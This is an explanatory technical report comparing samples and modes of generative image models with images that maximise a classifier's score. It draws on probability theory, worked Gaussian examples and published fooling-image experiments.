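# Probable images and maximum-score images: why a generative model's mode and a classifier's maximum look different

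## Samples, modes and maximum-score images: the terms and the question

A generative model of images is a neural network that produces new images resembling a training collection. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into categories such as "dog", "bathtub" or "face". Both can be used to make a picture of a face. A face generator turns random numbers into portraits that pass for photographs, while a search for the image that a classifier scores as most face-like tends to produce noise, repeated fragments and odd textures rather than a recognizable face. The image to which a generative model assigns the highest probability differs from both. When researchers compute it over pixels, it is often blank, blurred or cartoon-like.

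This difference became a point of dispute after *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on whether advanced AI threatens human survival, cited machine-made faces as a sign that networks learn complicated human concepts well. Critics replied that the relevant image was the most face-like one a search could find. The disagreement was then about which image "most face-like" describes.

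### From pixels to class scores

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. One can treat the photograph as a single point in a space with that many dimensions, usually called pixel space. The classifier passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. The score for class c and image x, written S(c, x), can take any value, positive or negative.

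A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp S(c, x) / Σ exp S(k, x), with the sum running over all classes k.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image scores of 5 for "face", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "bathtub". The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 95% for face, 5% for dog and less than 1% for bathtub. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. The probabilities sum to one over the labels for a given image, so they don't measure how common the image is or whether a camera would ever record it.

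During training the classifier receives labelled photographs, and an algorithm called back-propagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The weights then move a little in the direction that reduces it. The same calculation works on the other end of the network. If the weights stay fixed, back-propagation can work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for one class, and the pixels can move instead:

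new x = old x + η ∇S(c, old x)

Here ∇S (the gradient) is the list of those pixel-by-pixel effects, and η is a small step size. Gradient ascent on the input repeats this step hundreds of times.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used this method in 2009 on units inside unsupervised networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs. They looked for the image that maximises

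S(c, x) − λ‖x‖²,

where the second term is a penalty that grows with the squared pixel values. Some limit of this kind is necessary, since a score can go on rising as pixel values grow, and then no maximum exists. Their pixel values were centred on zero, so the penalty pulls the search back towards the average training image. They started from an all-zero image and added the average image to the result at the end.

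Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can rise when the score doesn't. In the three-class example, a search can bring the probability of "face" close to 100% without raising the face score, if it lowers the dog and bathtub scores far enough. The resulting image may look very unlike a dog but no more like a face than before. They also tried maximising the probability, and the results looked worse.

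The web tutorial *Image Generation with Classification Models I* applies the bare procedure to random noise. It takes a classifier of flower photographs, sets "daisy" as the target and adjusts the pixels over a thousand steps. (This first run uses the classification error; later ones on the same page use the raw score.) The final image does not look like a daisy or a field of daisies, yet the network classifies such images with confidence. The tutorial points out that the network had learned to tell one kind of flower photograph from another but had never had to tell flowers from every other possible arrangement of pixels.

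Fleuret's *Optimizing inputs*, a set of university course notes, gives a comparison that uses one number, height, instead of 150,528. A person three metres tall is more likely to be a man than a person two metres tall is, although practically no man is three metres tall. Suppose, for illustration, that men average 1.78 m and women 1.65 m, that both groups have a standard deviation of 7 cm, and that they are equally numerous. A classifier using height alone then gives "man" a probability of about 85% at 1.78 m and 99.95% at 2 m. At 3 m the probability differs from 100% by less than one part in a hundred trillion, yet that height is more than 17 standard deviations above the male average. The score for "man" keeps rising with height, so a search for the highest score would go on increasing the height indefinitely. Fleuret concludes that an input that maximises a score learned by telling classes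 apart need not be realistic.

### How a GAN and a diffusion model make images

A generative model describes how probability spreads over images, which a classifier does not. Its density, p(x), is the probability per unit of volume around the image x. Adding up density times volume over a region of pixel space gives the probability of that region. Some generative models provide a formula for p(x), and others only a procedure for producing images.

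A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is of the second kind. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a contest between two networks. The generator G receives a list of random numbers z, the latent, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image, either a real one from the training collection or one of the generator's, and puts out its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity,

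E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. The discriminator's weights change so as to raise it, and the generator's so as to lower it. In the original experiments the two took turns, one step each. Early on, when generated images are easy to spot, the second term hardly changes with the generator's weights, so in practice the generator trains to raise log D(G(z)), which gives it a stronger gradient to follow.

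After training, the generator makes a face from a fresh random z in a single pass. The discriminator isn't used, and no step searches for an image with a high score or high probability.

It is tempting to read the discriminator as a ready-made measure of how face-like an image is, and several people in the 2022 argument did. The mathematics does not support that reading. For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator is

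D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_data is the density of real images and p_gen that of generated ones. It is a comparison of two densities. Where real images are three times as dense as generated ones, D is 3/4, whether the image is a perfect portrait or a smudge. If the generator matches the data exactly, D equals 1/2 everywhere and prefers no image to any other. Actual training stops short of that point, so an actual discriminator still has preferences, but they reflect the current generator's mistakes. The proof also leaves D undefined for images that neither source produces, and an unrestricted search over pixels can easily end up among those.

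Diffusion models, which have replaced GANs in most image generation, work in many small steps. Training takes a real image, adds a random amount of noise and has the network estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Since many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, the best estimate is their average. The difference between this average and the noisy input gives a direction, and for noise of standard deviation σ that direction has an exact meaning:

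(average clean image − noisy image) / σ² = ∇ log p_σ(noisy image)

The right-hand side is the density gradient, which points in the direction where the log density of images with that much noise rises fastest. Diffusion papers call it "the score", but in this report "score" means only a classifier's score.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Sander Dieleman's blog post *The paradox of diffusion distillation* explains that in each step the network predicts the direction that removes noise, and the sampler moves the image a short way in that direction. Some samplers then add a little fresh noise. The steps have to be short because the predicted direction points toward an average of many plausible images, so one long step from heavy noise would produce a blur. Each short step removes some of the uncertainty, so the next prediction averages over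 a narrower set of images, and detail builds up from coarse to fine.

A diffusion model's sampler follows density gradients, but the density changes at every step, from that of pure noise to that of clean images. The steps are calibrated so that the images at each noise level are spread out as they should be at that level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) states that the whole construction aims to make the backward process pass through the same sequence of distributions as the process that added the noise. The sampler would instead climb to the most probable image if the density stayed the same and the sampler kept going until it reached the top.

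Men's heights show the difference between sampling and gradient ascent. Suppose an ideal diffusion model has learned the distribution of these heights and generates samples without adding fresh noise along the way. If it starts one standard deviation above the centre of the noise, it ends one standard deviation above the average height, at 1.85 m. If it starts two standard deviations below, it ends at 1.64 m. Plain gradient ascent on the density of heights would take both starting values to the peak at 1.78 m.

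### Three operations

Drawing a sample is the ordinary use of a generative model, and the notation for it is

x ~ p(x).

Sampling from a generative model produces images from each region of image space in proportion to that region's probability under the model. Each sample is a different image, and this variety is part of what the model has learned.

Finding the mode means looking for the single point of highest density:

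x = argmax p(x).

Finding the mode involves no chance, and the mode is unique unless two points tie. For the heights it is 1.78 m, which is an ordinary height. The mode of a face model may not be an ordinary face, though people expect it to be because of cases like the heights. With 150,528 numbers, nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which can lie far from the mode.

The third operation uses the classifier and no density at all:

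x = argmax S(c, x).

The maximum-score image is the image that a classifier scores highest for a given class. In practice, gradient ascent finds a local maximum, an image whose score no small change can raise, and different starting points lead to different local maxima. In *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, searches for "tractor" that also smoothed the image brought out a tyre tread in one run and a smokestack in another. Gradient ascent has the same limitation when it is used to search for a generative model's mode.

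A mode also depends on which numbers are used to describe the object. Suppose a machine cuts cubes whose sides are spread evenly between zero and one metre. The probability density is the same for every side length in that range, but the density over volume is highest at zero, because the tenth of the cubes with sides under 10 cm all have volumes below a thousandth of a cubic metre. The machine produces the same cubes under either description, so the samples don't change. Similarly, an image can be described by its pixels or by the latent that produced it. A generator that maps many latents to a small set of images makes the pixel density high there, even if each of those latents is improbable. A reference to the mode of an image model should therefore specify whether it means the mode in pixels or in latents.

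### What "maximum likelihood" means

The phrase "maximum likelihood" sounds like another name for the mode, and the resemblance has caused a good deal of confusion. It names a way of training. Given training images x₁ to x_N and a model with weights φ, maximum likelihood selects the weights that give the training images the highest average log density:

φ = argmax of (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ; φ).

The images stay fixed here and the weights vary. A search for the mode does the reverse.

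Lai and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, maximum-likelihood training is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is the average over real images of log p_data(x) − log p(x; φ). The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to any kind of image that makes up a nonzero share of the data. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the model to spread its probability over every pose, age and lighting in the collection. The training formula evaluates the model's density only at training images, so it does not directly require the model's densest point to look like a face.

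Autoregressive models generate an image one value at a time, and normalizing flows transform noise into images with a reversible function. Both have densities that can be computed exactly, so they train directly on the likelihood. Diffusion models train on a bound on the likelihood instead. With either kind of training, the models normally generate an image by drawing a sample from p(x), not by searching for the most likely image.

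GANs are trained without computing the likelihood of images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator is trained by something equivalent to maximum likelihood, but this is the likelihood of the labels "real" and "generated", given the images. The generator has no formula for p(x), so to compare it with other models, they had to place a small Gaussian bump on each of many generated samples and measure the combined density at held-out real images. They warned that this estimate is noisy and works badly in high dimensions.

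Lai and colleagues point out that a GAN's pixel density may not exist. If the latent z holds 100 numbers and the image holds 150,528, all the images the generator can make lie on a thin sheet in pixel space. The sheet has no volume, so probability per unit of volume has no finite value on it. The latent space does have a density, because the random numbers usually follow a Gaussian distribution, which is densest where all of them are zero. The generator can turn that point into an image, but the image is not necessarily the most probable arrangement of pixels.

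## What probability theory predicts for each operation

The joint distribution of images and labels determines both a perfect classifier and a perfect generative model. Probability theory therefore predicts what each operation would return if the networks had learned everything correctly, and the three images would differ even then.

### What a perfect classifier rewards

One can split the joint density of an image x and a label y in two ways, as p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x | y) p(y). Setting the two products equal and taking logarithms gives Bayes' rule:

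log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The left side is the log probability that a perfect classifier assigns to label y. On the right, p(x | y) is the density of the image among members of the class, p(y) is the share of the class in the whole collection, and p(x) is the density of the image among all images. A search over images keeps the class fixed, so log p(y) is constant and the search maximises log p(x | y) − log p(x). The highest-scoring images are therefore those whose density within the class is greatest relative to their density among all images.

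Suppose a tenth of all photographs show real faces. Head-and-shoulders views make up 20% of these face photographs, or 2% of all photographs. Another 0.5% of all photographs are head-and-shoulders views of statues and mannequins. Close-ups of an eye and a freckled cheek make up only 0.1% of face photographs, but all such close-ups show real faces. A perfect classifier then gives "face" a probability of 80% for the head-and-shoulders view and 100% for the close-up, although head-and-shoulders views are 200 times as common among face photographs. The close-up gets the higher probability because mannequins rarely have freckles, so it rules out the alternatives better.

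The image with the highest class probability is therefore the most diagnostic one, and it may not be typical of the class. Fleuret's three-metre man is an extreme example. Moving log p(x) to the other side of the identity gives log p(x | y), the log density of images within the class. Guidance in diffusion models starts from this rearrangement.

Simonyan and colleagues, however, maximised raw class scores and not probabilities. Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, a perfect classifier can have any scores of the form

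S(y, x) = log p(y | x) + a(x),

where a(x) is the same for every class. If a(x) is zero everywhere, the maximum-score image is the most diagnostic image. If a(x) happens to equal log p(x), the score is the log joint density, and the maximum-score image is the mode of the class. Training on labels does not settle which of these holds.

The blog post *Classifiers as generators* treats a(x), the log of the summed exponentials of the scores, as an estimate of log p(x). It searched for the image to which a handwritten-digit classifier gave the highest probability of "zero". The resulting image did not look like a zero, although the network classified it as one with 99.9% certainty. The log-probability is the raw score minus a(x), so if a(x) estimates log p(x), maximising the probability pushes the search away from realistic images. When the search rewarded a(x) instead, it produced a somewhat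 recognisable zero. This is only one image from one small network, and rewarding a(x) could improve the result even if a(x) is a poor estimate of log p(x).

### Two classes in 3,072 dimensions

A small model with exact formulas shows how much the results of the three operations can differ. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that images of class "plus" follow a normal distribution centred at a fixed pattern m, and images of class "minus" follow one centred at −m. Within each class, the numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity. The pattern has length |m| = 3, and the two classes are equally common.

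For such a distribution, log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, as Bob Carpenter explains in a 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistics. The log-odds, which are the log probability of "plus" minus that of "minus", follow directly:

−½|x − m|² + ½|x + m|² = 2 m·x

Here m·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers in m and x. The log-odds depend only on how much of the pattern m the image contains.

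The mode of class "plus" is m, where the log-odds are 2 × 9 = 18. A sample is m plus random noise z, so its log-odds are 18 + 2 m·z. The term 2 m·z has mean zero and standard deviation 2 × 3 = 6. At log-odds of 18, the chance that the image belongs to the other class is already about one in 66 million.

The search needs a limit on the size of x here too. A natural choice is a radius of 55.4 (the square root of 3,072) around the origin, because ordinary samples lie at about that distance. The point with the highest log-odds within this limit is m stretched to length 55.4, where the log-odds are 2 × 3 × 55.4, or about 332.

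The maximum-score point has a higher log density than a typical sample. A typical sample differs from m by noise with a squared length of about 3,072, so its log density is about 1,536 below the mode's. The maximum-score point is 55.4 − 3 = 52.4 units from m, so its log density is 52.4²/2, or about 1,373, below the mode's.

| Point | Log-odds | Log density relative to the mode | Offset from m, along the direction of m |
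|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical sample | 18 ± 6 | −1,536 ± 39 | 0 ± 1 |
| Maximum-score point, radius 55.4 | 332 | −1,373 | 52.4 |
| Point in the same direction, radius 58.4 | 350 | −1,536 | 55.4 |

The maximum-score point therefore has about 10⁷¹ times the probability density of a typical sample. It also lies about 52 standard deviations from the class centre along m, and the chance that a sample lies that far out is less than one in 10⁵⁹⁰. A filter that rejected low-density images would reject ordinary samples before this point.

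If the pattern is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers, it shifts each of them by only 0.05, while the noise has size 1. Viewed as an image, a sample then looks like grain, with the pattern too faint to see. The mode is the same faint pattern without the grain, so it looks almost uniform. The maximum-score image also has no grain, but its pattern is more than 18 times as strong as in any ordinary member of the class. Both the densities and the classifier are exact, so these differences don't come from errors in learning.

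The same example shows what Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on squared pixel values does. Let the two class scores be m·x and −m·x, which differ by 2 m·x as required. The penalised search then maximises m·x − λ|x|², which gives x = m/(2λ). With λ = ½ this is the mode, because m·x − ½|x|² is the log density of the class up to a constant. With λ = 0.027 it is the extreme point at radius 55.4. Weakening the penalty exaggerates the pattern in the mode, but no value of λ produces the grain of a sample. Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so a squared penalty of any strength is a poor substitute for their log density.

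### Density, volume and the typical set

Samples rarely fall near the mode because the probability of a region is density multiplied by volume, and there is very little volume near the mode. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷², roughly 10⁹²⁵. Density falls with distance from the mode, but at first volume grows much faster than density falls. Their product peaks at a distance of about 55.4, and 99% of samples lie between about 53.6 and 57.2 units from the mode. The effect is mild in three dimensions, which is why people's intuitions about peaks and averages rarely lead them to expect it.

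Carpenter shows the same thing without any geometry, using 100 trials that each succeed with a probability of 80%. Suppose each trial is a pixel that is white if the trial succeeds and black if it fails. The most probable single picture is entirely white, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular picture with 80 white pixels and 20 black ones has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², a trillion times smaller. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such pictures, and together they account for about 10% of all draws. In a million simulated runs, Carpenter's number of successes ranged from 59 to 96, so the all-white picture never came up.

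A perfectly correct model can therefore have a blank image as its mode. Each pixel in the blank image has its most likely value, but pixels rarely all take their most likely values at once.

For the typical set, where nearly all samples fall, information theory has a formal definition, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, state for N independent draws. The draws count as typical if

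|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and ε is a chosen tolerance. For a single image, N is 1 and the condition requires a log density close to the average for samples. In Carpenter's simulation of a normal distribution with 256 dimensions, 99% of the draws had log densities between −395 and −336, while the mode had −235. No draw from the central 99% came within 100 units of the mode's log density.

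The definition depends only on density, so an extreme point can satisfy it. The last point in the table has the same log density as a typical sample, but it lies 55.4 standard deviations from the centre, all in the single direction m. Most samples of class "plus" are just as far from the centre, but their distance is spread over thousands of directions, with about one standard deviation in each. Detecting the difference requires a second measurement, such as the log-odds.

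The measurement also has to be chosen. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution, even for a single number. One can make any individual sample look abnormal by choosing a region that leaves it out. In the example, however, m was fixed before anyone looked at the sample, because it is the direction that separates the classes.

In simple models such as these, typical log densities fall in a narrow band, but Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured a very wide band for photographs. Ordinary sampling can also miss the densest images in image models. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found images far denser than any that the models' usual samplers return.

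Researchers also disagree about how much the typical set explains. Generative models sometimes give higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those in the training collection. One explanation is that the unfamiliar images, like the mode, lie in a high-density region that samples almost never reach. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation and attribute the high densities to errors in the models. Le Lan and Dinh answer that this diagnosis assumes the two kinds of image never overlap, and that the slightest Gaussian noise on either kind would make them overlap. The disagreement is about particular collections of images, and neither side disputes that a high-dimensional normal distribution has its mode outside its typical set. A blank mode in a real model could result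 from this property, from model errors, or from both.

### Modes move when the coordinates change

The change-of-variables formula gives the exact change in density between two descriptions of the same object, such as the side and the volume of a machine-cut cube. Let f be a reversible relabelling that turns x into z = f(x). Then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volumes there. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, while the probability of every region stays the same.

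The log-normal distribution is the simplest useful case. Suppose the logarithm of a pixel's brightness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On the log scale the mode is 0, which corresponds to a brightness of 1. On the raw scale the density is

p(x) = exp(−(log x)²/2) / (x √(2π)),

and the extra factor of 1/x, which comes from the relabelling, moves the peak down to e⁻¹, or 0.37. Both answers are correct. They describe the same pixel and the same samples, and they disagree about the most probable brightness.

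This is also a simple image generator. It draws a latent z from a standard normal distribution and outputs exp(z), using 3,072 independent latents to make a whole image. Its latent-space mode, where every latent is 0, is a uniform image with a brightness of 1. Its pixel-space mode, where every latent is −1, is a darker uniform image with a brightness of 0.37. Samples are speckled, with half the values below 1 and about one in six above 2.7.

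For any reversible generator G, the formula becomes

log p_X(G(z)) = log p_Z(z) − log |det J_G(z)|.

A search for the latent-space mode maximizes only the latent density. A search for the pixel-space mode also favors regions where the generator compresses latent space into a smaller volume of images. The two searches agree only in special cases, such as when the generator stretches every region equally. A GAN with fewer latent dimensions than pixels has only a latent-space mode, because it has no density over pixel space.

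Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, some continuous reversible relabelling makes it uniform, so no point is denser than another. They also prove that a different relabelling can give each point almost any chosen density, even if it changes only one coordinate. The 2022 paper *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* applies the same reasoning to searches for rare signals among background events. A change of variables can remove the low-density regions where such a search would look.

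Le Lan and Dinh show how to relabel points in two or more dimensions so that any two chosen points exchange densities while the overall distribution stays the same. Two generators could therefore use the same Gaussian latents and produce the same faces with the same frequencies, yet turn the all-zero latent into different faces. So the face at the latent-space mode depends partly on how training happened to arrange the latents.

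Pixel coordinates aren't neutral either. Le Lan and Dinh made an image of 15,625 pixels whose exact density they knew. Most of the pixels were shades of black and a few were white, but the white values occupied such a small volume that white had the same density as black. One shade of dark grey had a tenth of that density. A density test therefore picks out the dark grey pixels as unusual, although a person would pick out the white ones.

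A perfect classifier, by contrast, gives the highest class probability to the same image whether one describes images by pixels, by logarithms of pixels or by latents that can reproduce every image. Relabelling divides both p(x | y) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. A trained network's class score also keeps its maximum at the same image, provided that one converts each relabelled image back to pixels before applying the network.

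The coordinates can still affect a search in practice. They change the direction of each gradient step, so the search may arrive at a different local maximum. A limit on size also depends on the coordinates, since a ball of radius 55.4 in pixels is not a ball in log pixels. Using a ball in log pixels instead can move the maximum within the limit.

Le Lan and Dinh cite Christopher Bishop's interpretation of a density as the ratio of p(x) to a uniform background density. Under this interpretation, the mode of the face density is the image that best distinguishes faces from uniformly random arrangements of pixels. A change of coordinates changes which background counts as uniform. An ordinary classifier instead compares faces with other classes, such as dogs and bathtubs, so its maximum is the image that best distinguishes faces from those classes.

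### Three causes of strange maximum-score images

A maximum-score image can look strange because the objective ignores p(x), because the learned function is unconstrained away from its training data, or because the search goes to the extreme of the function. A single strange image is not enough to identify the cause. In the example with two normal classes, the image is strange even though the classifier is exact, so learning errors are not the cause there.

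To measure the effect of leaving out p(x), an experimenter would need a classifier without learning errors. No such classifier exists for photographs, but the experimenter could create an artificial world that has one by training one normalizing flow on faces and another on dogs, then treating images drawn from the two flows as the only images there are. The flows have exact densities, so Bayes' rule gives the exact p(y | x) for that world. The experimenter would then run two searches with the same starting images, step sizes and number of steps, one maximising log p(y | x) and the other maximising log p(y | x) + log p(x). Any difference between the results would come from the density term. Theory predicts that this term would move the search towards the mode of the class, so the resulting picture would probably be less exaggerated but still not realistic.

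Adding a density term to an ordinary trained classifier would be a less informative test because it would change two of the three causes at once. The term would change the objective, and it would also keep the search near the training images, where the network's scores are more reliable.

Learning theory gives good reason to expect errors away from the training data. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a classifier that is correct everywhere the data distribution covers. Such a classifier can still have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that it classifies wrongly, in any part of the input space that the distribution leaves uncovered. If the distribution covers the whole space, the classifier has no adversarial examples.

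Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type built from functions that replace negative numbers with zero, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. This follows from their structure. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear formula plus a constant in each one. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a last region and stays there, so every class score then changes at a constant rate. If one score rises by 0.2 per unit of distance and its only rival by 0.1, the gap after 100 units is 10, which gives the first class a softmax probability of 99.995% even if no training image lies near that point.

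Pixel values are bounded, so a search over real images can't move outward forever. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore can't become arbitrarily high on such inputs, though it can still be very high. To lower it for images, Hein and colleagues included noise images in training and penalised the most confident prediction in the neighbourhood of each. This reduced confidence far from the data and kept the accuracy of ordinary training. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes as a ReLU network's input moves far away.

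High confidence far from the data can be correct, though. In the example with two normal classes, the correct log-odds also rise without limit along m, so a network that became less confident there would give incorrect probabilities unless there were a third kind of image. Both remedies therefore change the classifier's task from distinguishing plus from minus to something closer to distinguishing plus, minus and neither. Even if they improved maximum-score images, that would not show that the original network had extrapolated wrongly.

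The artificial world of flows allows a cleaner test of extrapolation. The experimenter would train an ordinary network on labelled images from the flows, then run the same search on both the network's log probability and the exact log p(y | x). Both searches would ignore p(x) and optimize to the same degree, so any noise or fragments found only in the network's image would have to come from the learned function.

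Generative models can also extrapolate badly, which affects their modes. Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate the density gradient of a mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, both centred at zero but with different spreads. Nearly all the training data lay close to two spherical shells. The estimated gradient was accurate there but inaccurate elsewhere, and the densities reconstructed from it were wrong. Their own method, which also trains on how density changes with the noise level, recovered the correct densities. The mixture's mode is at its centre, where there was no training data, so an unexpected mode in an image model may be partly an estimation error.

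The remaining cause is how far the search goes. In the example with two normal classes, the best of a million samples of class "plus" would have log-odds of about 47, while gradient ascent reaches 332 at the chosen limit. That best sample would be almost five standard deviations out along m but ordinary in every other direction. However, choosing the best of many samples does not isolate the effect of the search, because all the candidates come from p(x).

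A better test would keep the classifier, the objective and the starting image fixed and change only the stopping point. One search would stop when the score reached the average for real members of the class, and another would continue to the limit. Suppose the search in the example starts from pure grain with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient of the log-odds is 2m everywhere, so each step adds a little more of the pattern and leaves the rest of the grain unchanged. If the search stops at log-odds of 18, the result is grain plus the pattern at its normal strength, which looks just like a sample. If it continues to 332, the grain is the same but the pattern is more than 18 times its normal strength. Stopping early produces a sample-like image here because pure grain already has the right statistics in every direction except m. Photographs do not consist of independent noise, so for them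 the test would have to start from an image that already looks natural.

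## Experiments that maximise a classifier's score directly

The first published searches of this kind started from random pixels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, trained three-layer networks without labels on 2.5 million handwritten digits and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. They then picked a unit and changed the pixels along the gradient of its activation to increase it. To limit the pixel values, they rescaled the image after every step so that its norm matched the average norm of the training images. From nine random starts, most runs for a given unit arrived at roughly the same image.

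One of the networks Erhan and colleagues studied was a deep belief network, which is also a generative model. They could hold one of its units on and sample from the rest of the network, so they could get both samples and a maximum-activation image for the same unit. For the digits, the samples looked much more like training examples, while the maximum-activation images looked more like parts of images. They thought the parts might show more accurately what one unit does, because a full sample also depends on all the other units. They also used Bayes' rule to show that the two methods should agree when the images that switch the unit on all cluster around a single image. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on one maximum, and the average of the samples was no longer interpretable.

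This is an early comparison of two of the three operations inside one network, but the operations differ in two ways. Sampling takes p(x) into account, and it doesn't push the unit to its extreme. Either difference could explain why one picture is a digit and the other a stroke.

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues ran their penalised search on a photograph classifier whose top prediction was wrong 39.7% of the time. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class in one picture. Dog faces, fox ears and cup handles are recognisable, and the ears repeat across the frame. Simonyan and colleagues did not report the classifier's confidence in these images.

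### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did report the networks' confidence in the generated images. They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They tested two networks: LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection with an error rate of 42.6%. Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, copies one of these images at random and mutates the copy. The copy then replaces the best image for any class to which the network assigns it a higher probability.

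The algorithm represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. This network combines functions such as sines and Gaussians, so one mutation can change the whole picture, and the network easily produces symmetry and repetition. People had already used the same encoding on the website PicBreeder to breed pictures of recognisable objects by choosing the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for those pictures often matched the breeder's, so the encoding can express images that both people and networks recognise.

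| Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, direct encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits, indirect encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet classes, direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet classes, indirect encoding | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | none | 60.3% |

The directly encoded digits looked like television static. The indirectly encoded ones had more strokes, with vertical bars in many of the "1"s, but people would not have read them as digits either. For ImageNet, the direct encoding mostly failed, although it still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. The indirect encoding produced the images that made the paper well known, such as a grid of button-like squares for "remote control" and red stitching on white for "baseball". A viewer who is told the class can often see where the label came from. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that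 evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class, not all the features its members usually have. When they erased some of the repeated elements, the classifier's confidence in many images dropped slightly, so the repetition was not just a by-product of the encoding.

Real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly had a median confidence of 86.7%, almost the same as the fooling images (see the last two rows of the table). An image can therefore be unrecognisable without getting a higher confidence than an ordinary photograph. This weakens the idea that maximum-score images look strange only because the search pushes their scores beyond those of real photographs, though Nguyen and colleagues did not report raw scores, which may have differed more.

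Some fooling images also carried over between networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave 99% confidence to only 6.1%. About a fifth kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. So what evolution found depends partly on the collection of photographs or this way of training, and partly on the individual network. When three networks were averaged, the search still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

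Nguyen and colleagues then tried to train networks to recognise fooling images. They added an extra class containing the indirectly encoded images that had fooled the old network, trained a new network and evolved images against it. With digits, they repeated this until they had fifteen networks and fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for new fooling images fell to 73% and 76% in two rounds but was back up to 99.15% in the last. With ImageNet, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%.

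The success on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class, although it had never seen any like them. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from simple digits. A search with a different encoding might have fooled the network as well as before.

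### Winning by suppressing the other classes

Both the evolutionary runs and a repeat of the gradient search that Nguyen and colleagues carried out rewarded the softmax probability. The gradient of its logarithm shows what such a search does at each step:

∇ log P(c | x) = ∇S(c, x) − Σ P(k | x) ∇S(k, x)

The first term raises the target class's score, and the sum lowers every class's score in proportion to that class's current probability. The target's probability can therefore rise while its score stays the same, as in the example with face, dog and bathtub. With 1,000 classes and all scores starting at zero, lowering the other 999 scores to −11.5 raises the target's probability to 99%, just as raising its own score to 11.5 would.

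AlexNet's results for dogs and cats fit this account. ImageNet has many breeds as separate classes, and AlexNet's confidence in the images evolved for those classes stayed low. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to find a picture that scores high for one kind of spaniel and low for all the related ones. Another explanation they offer is that the network was harder to fool about cats and dogs because it was trained on more images of them than of anything else.

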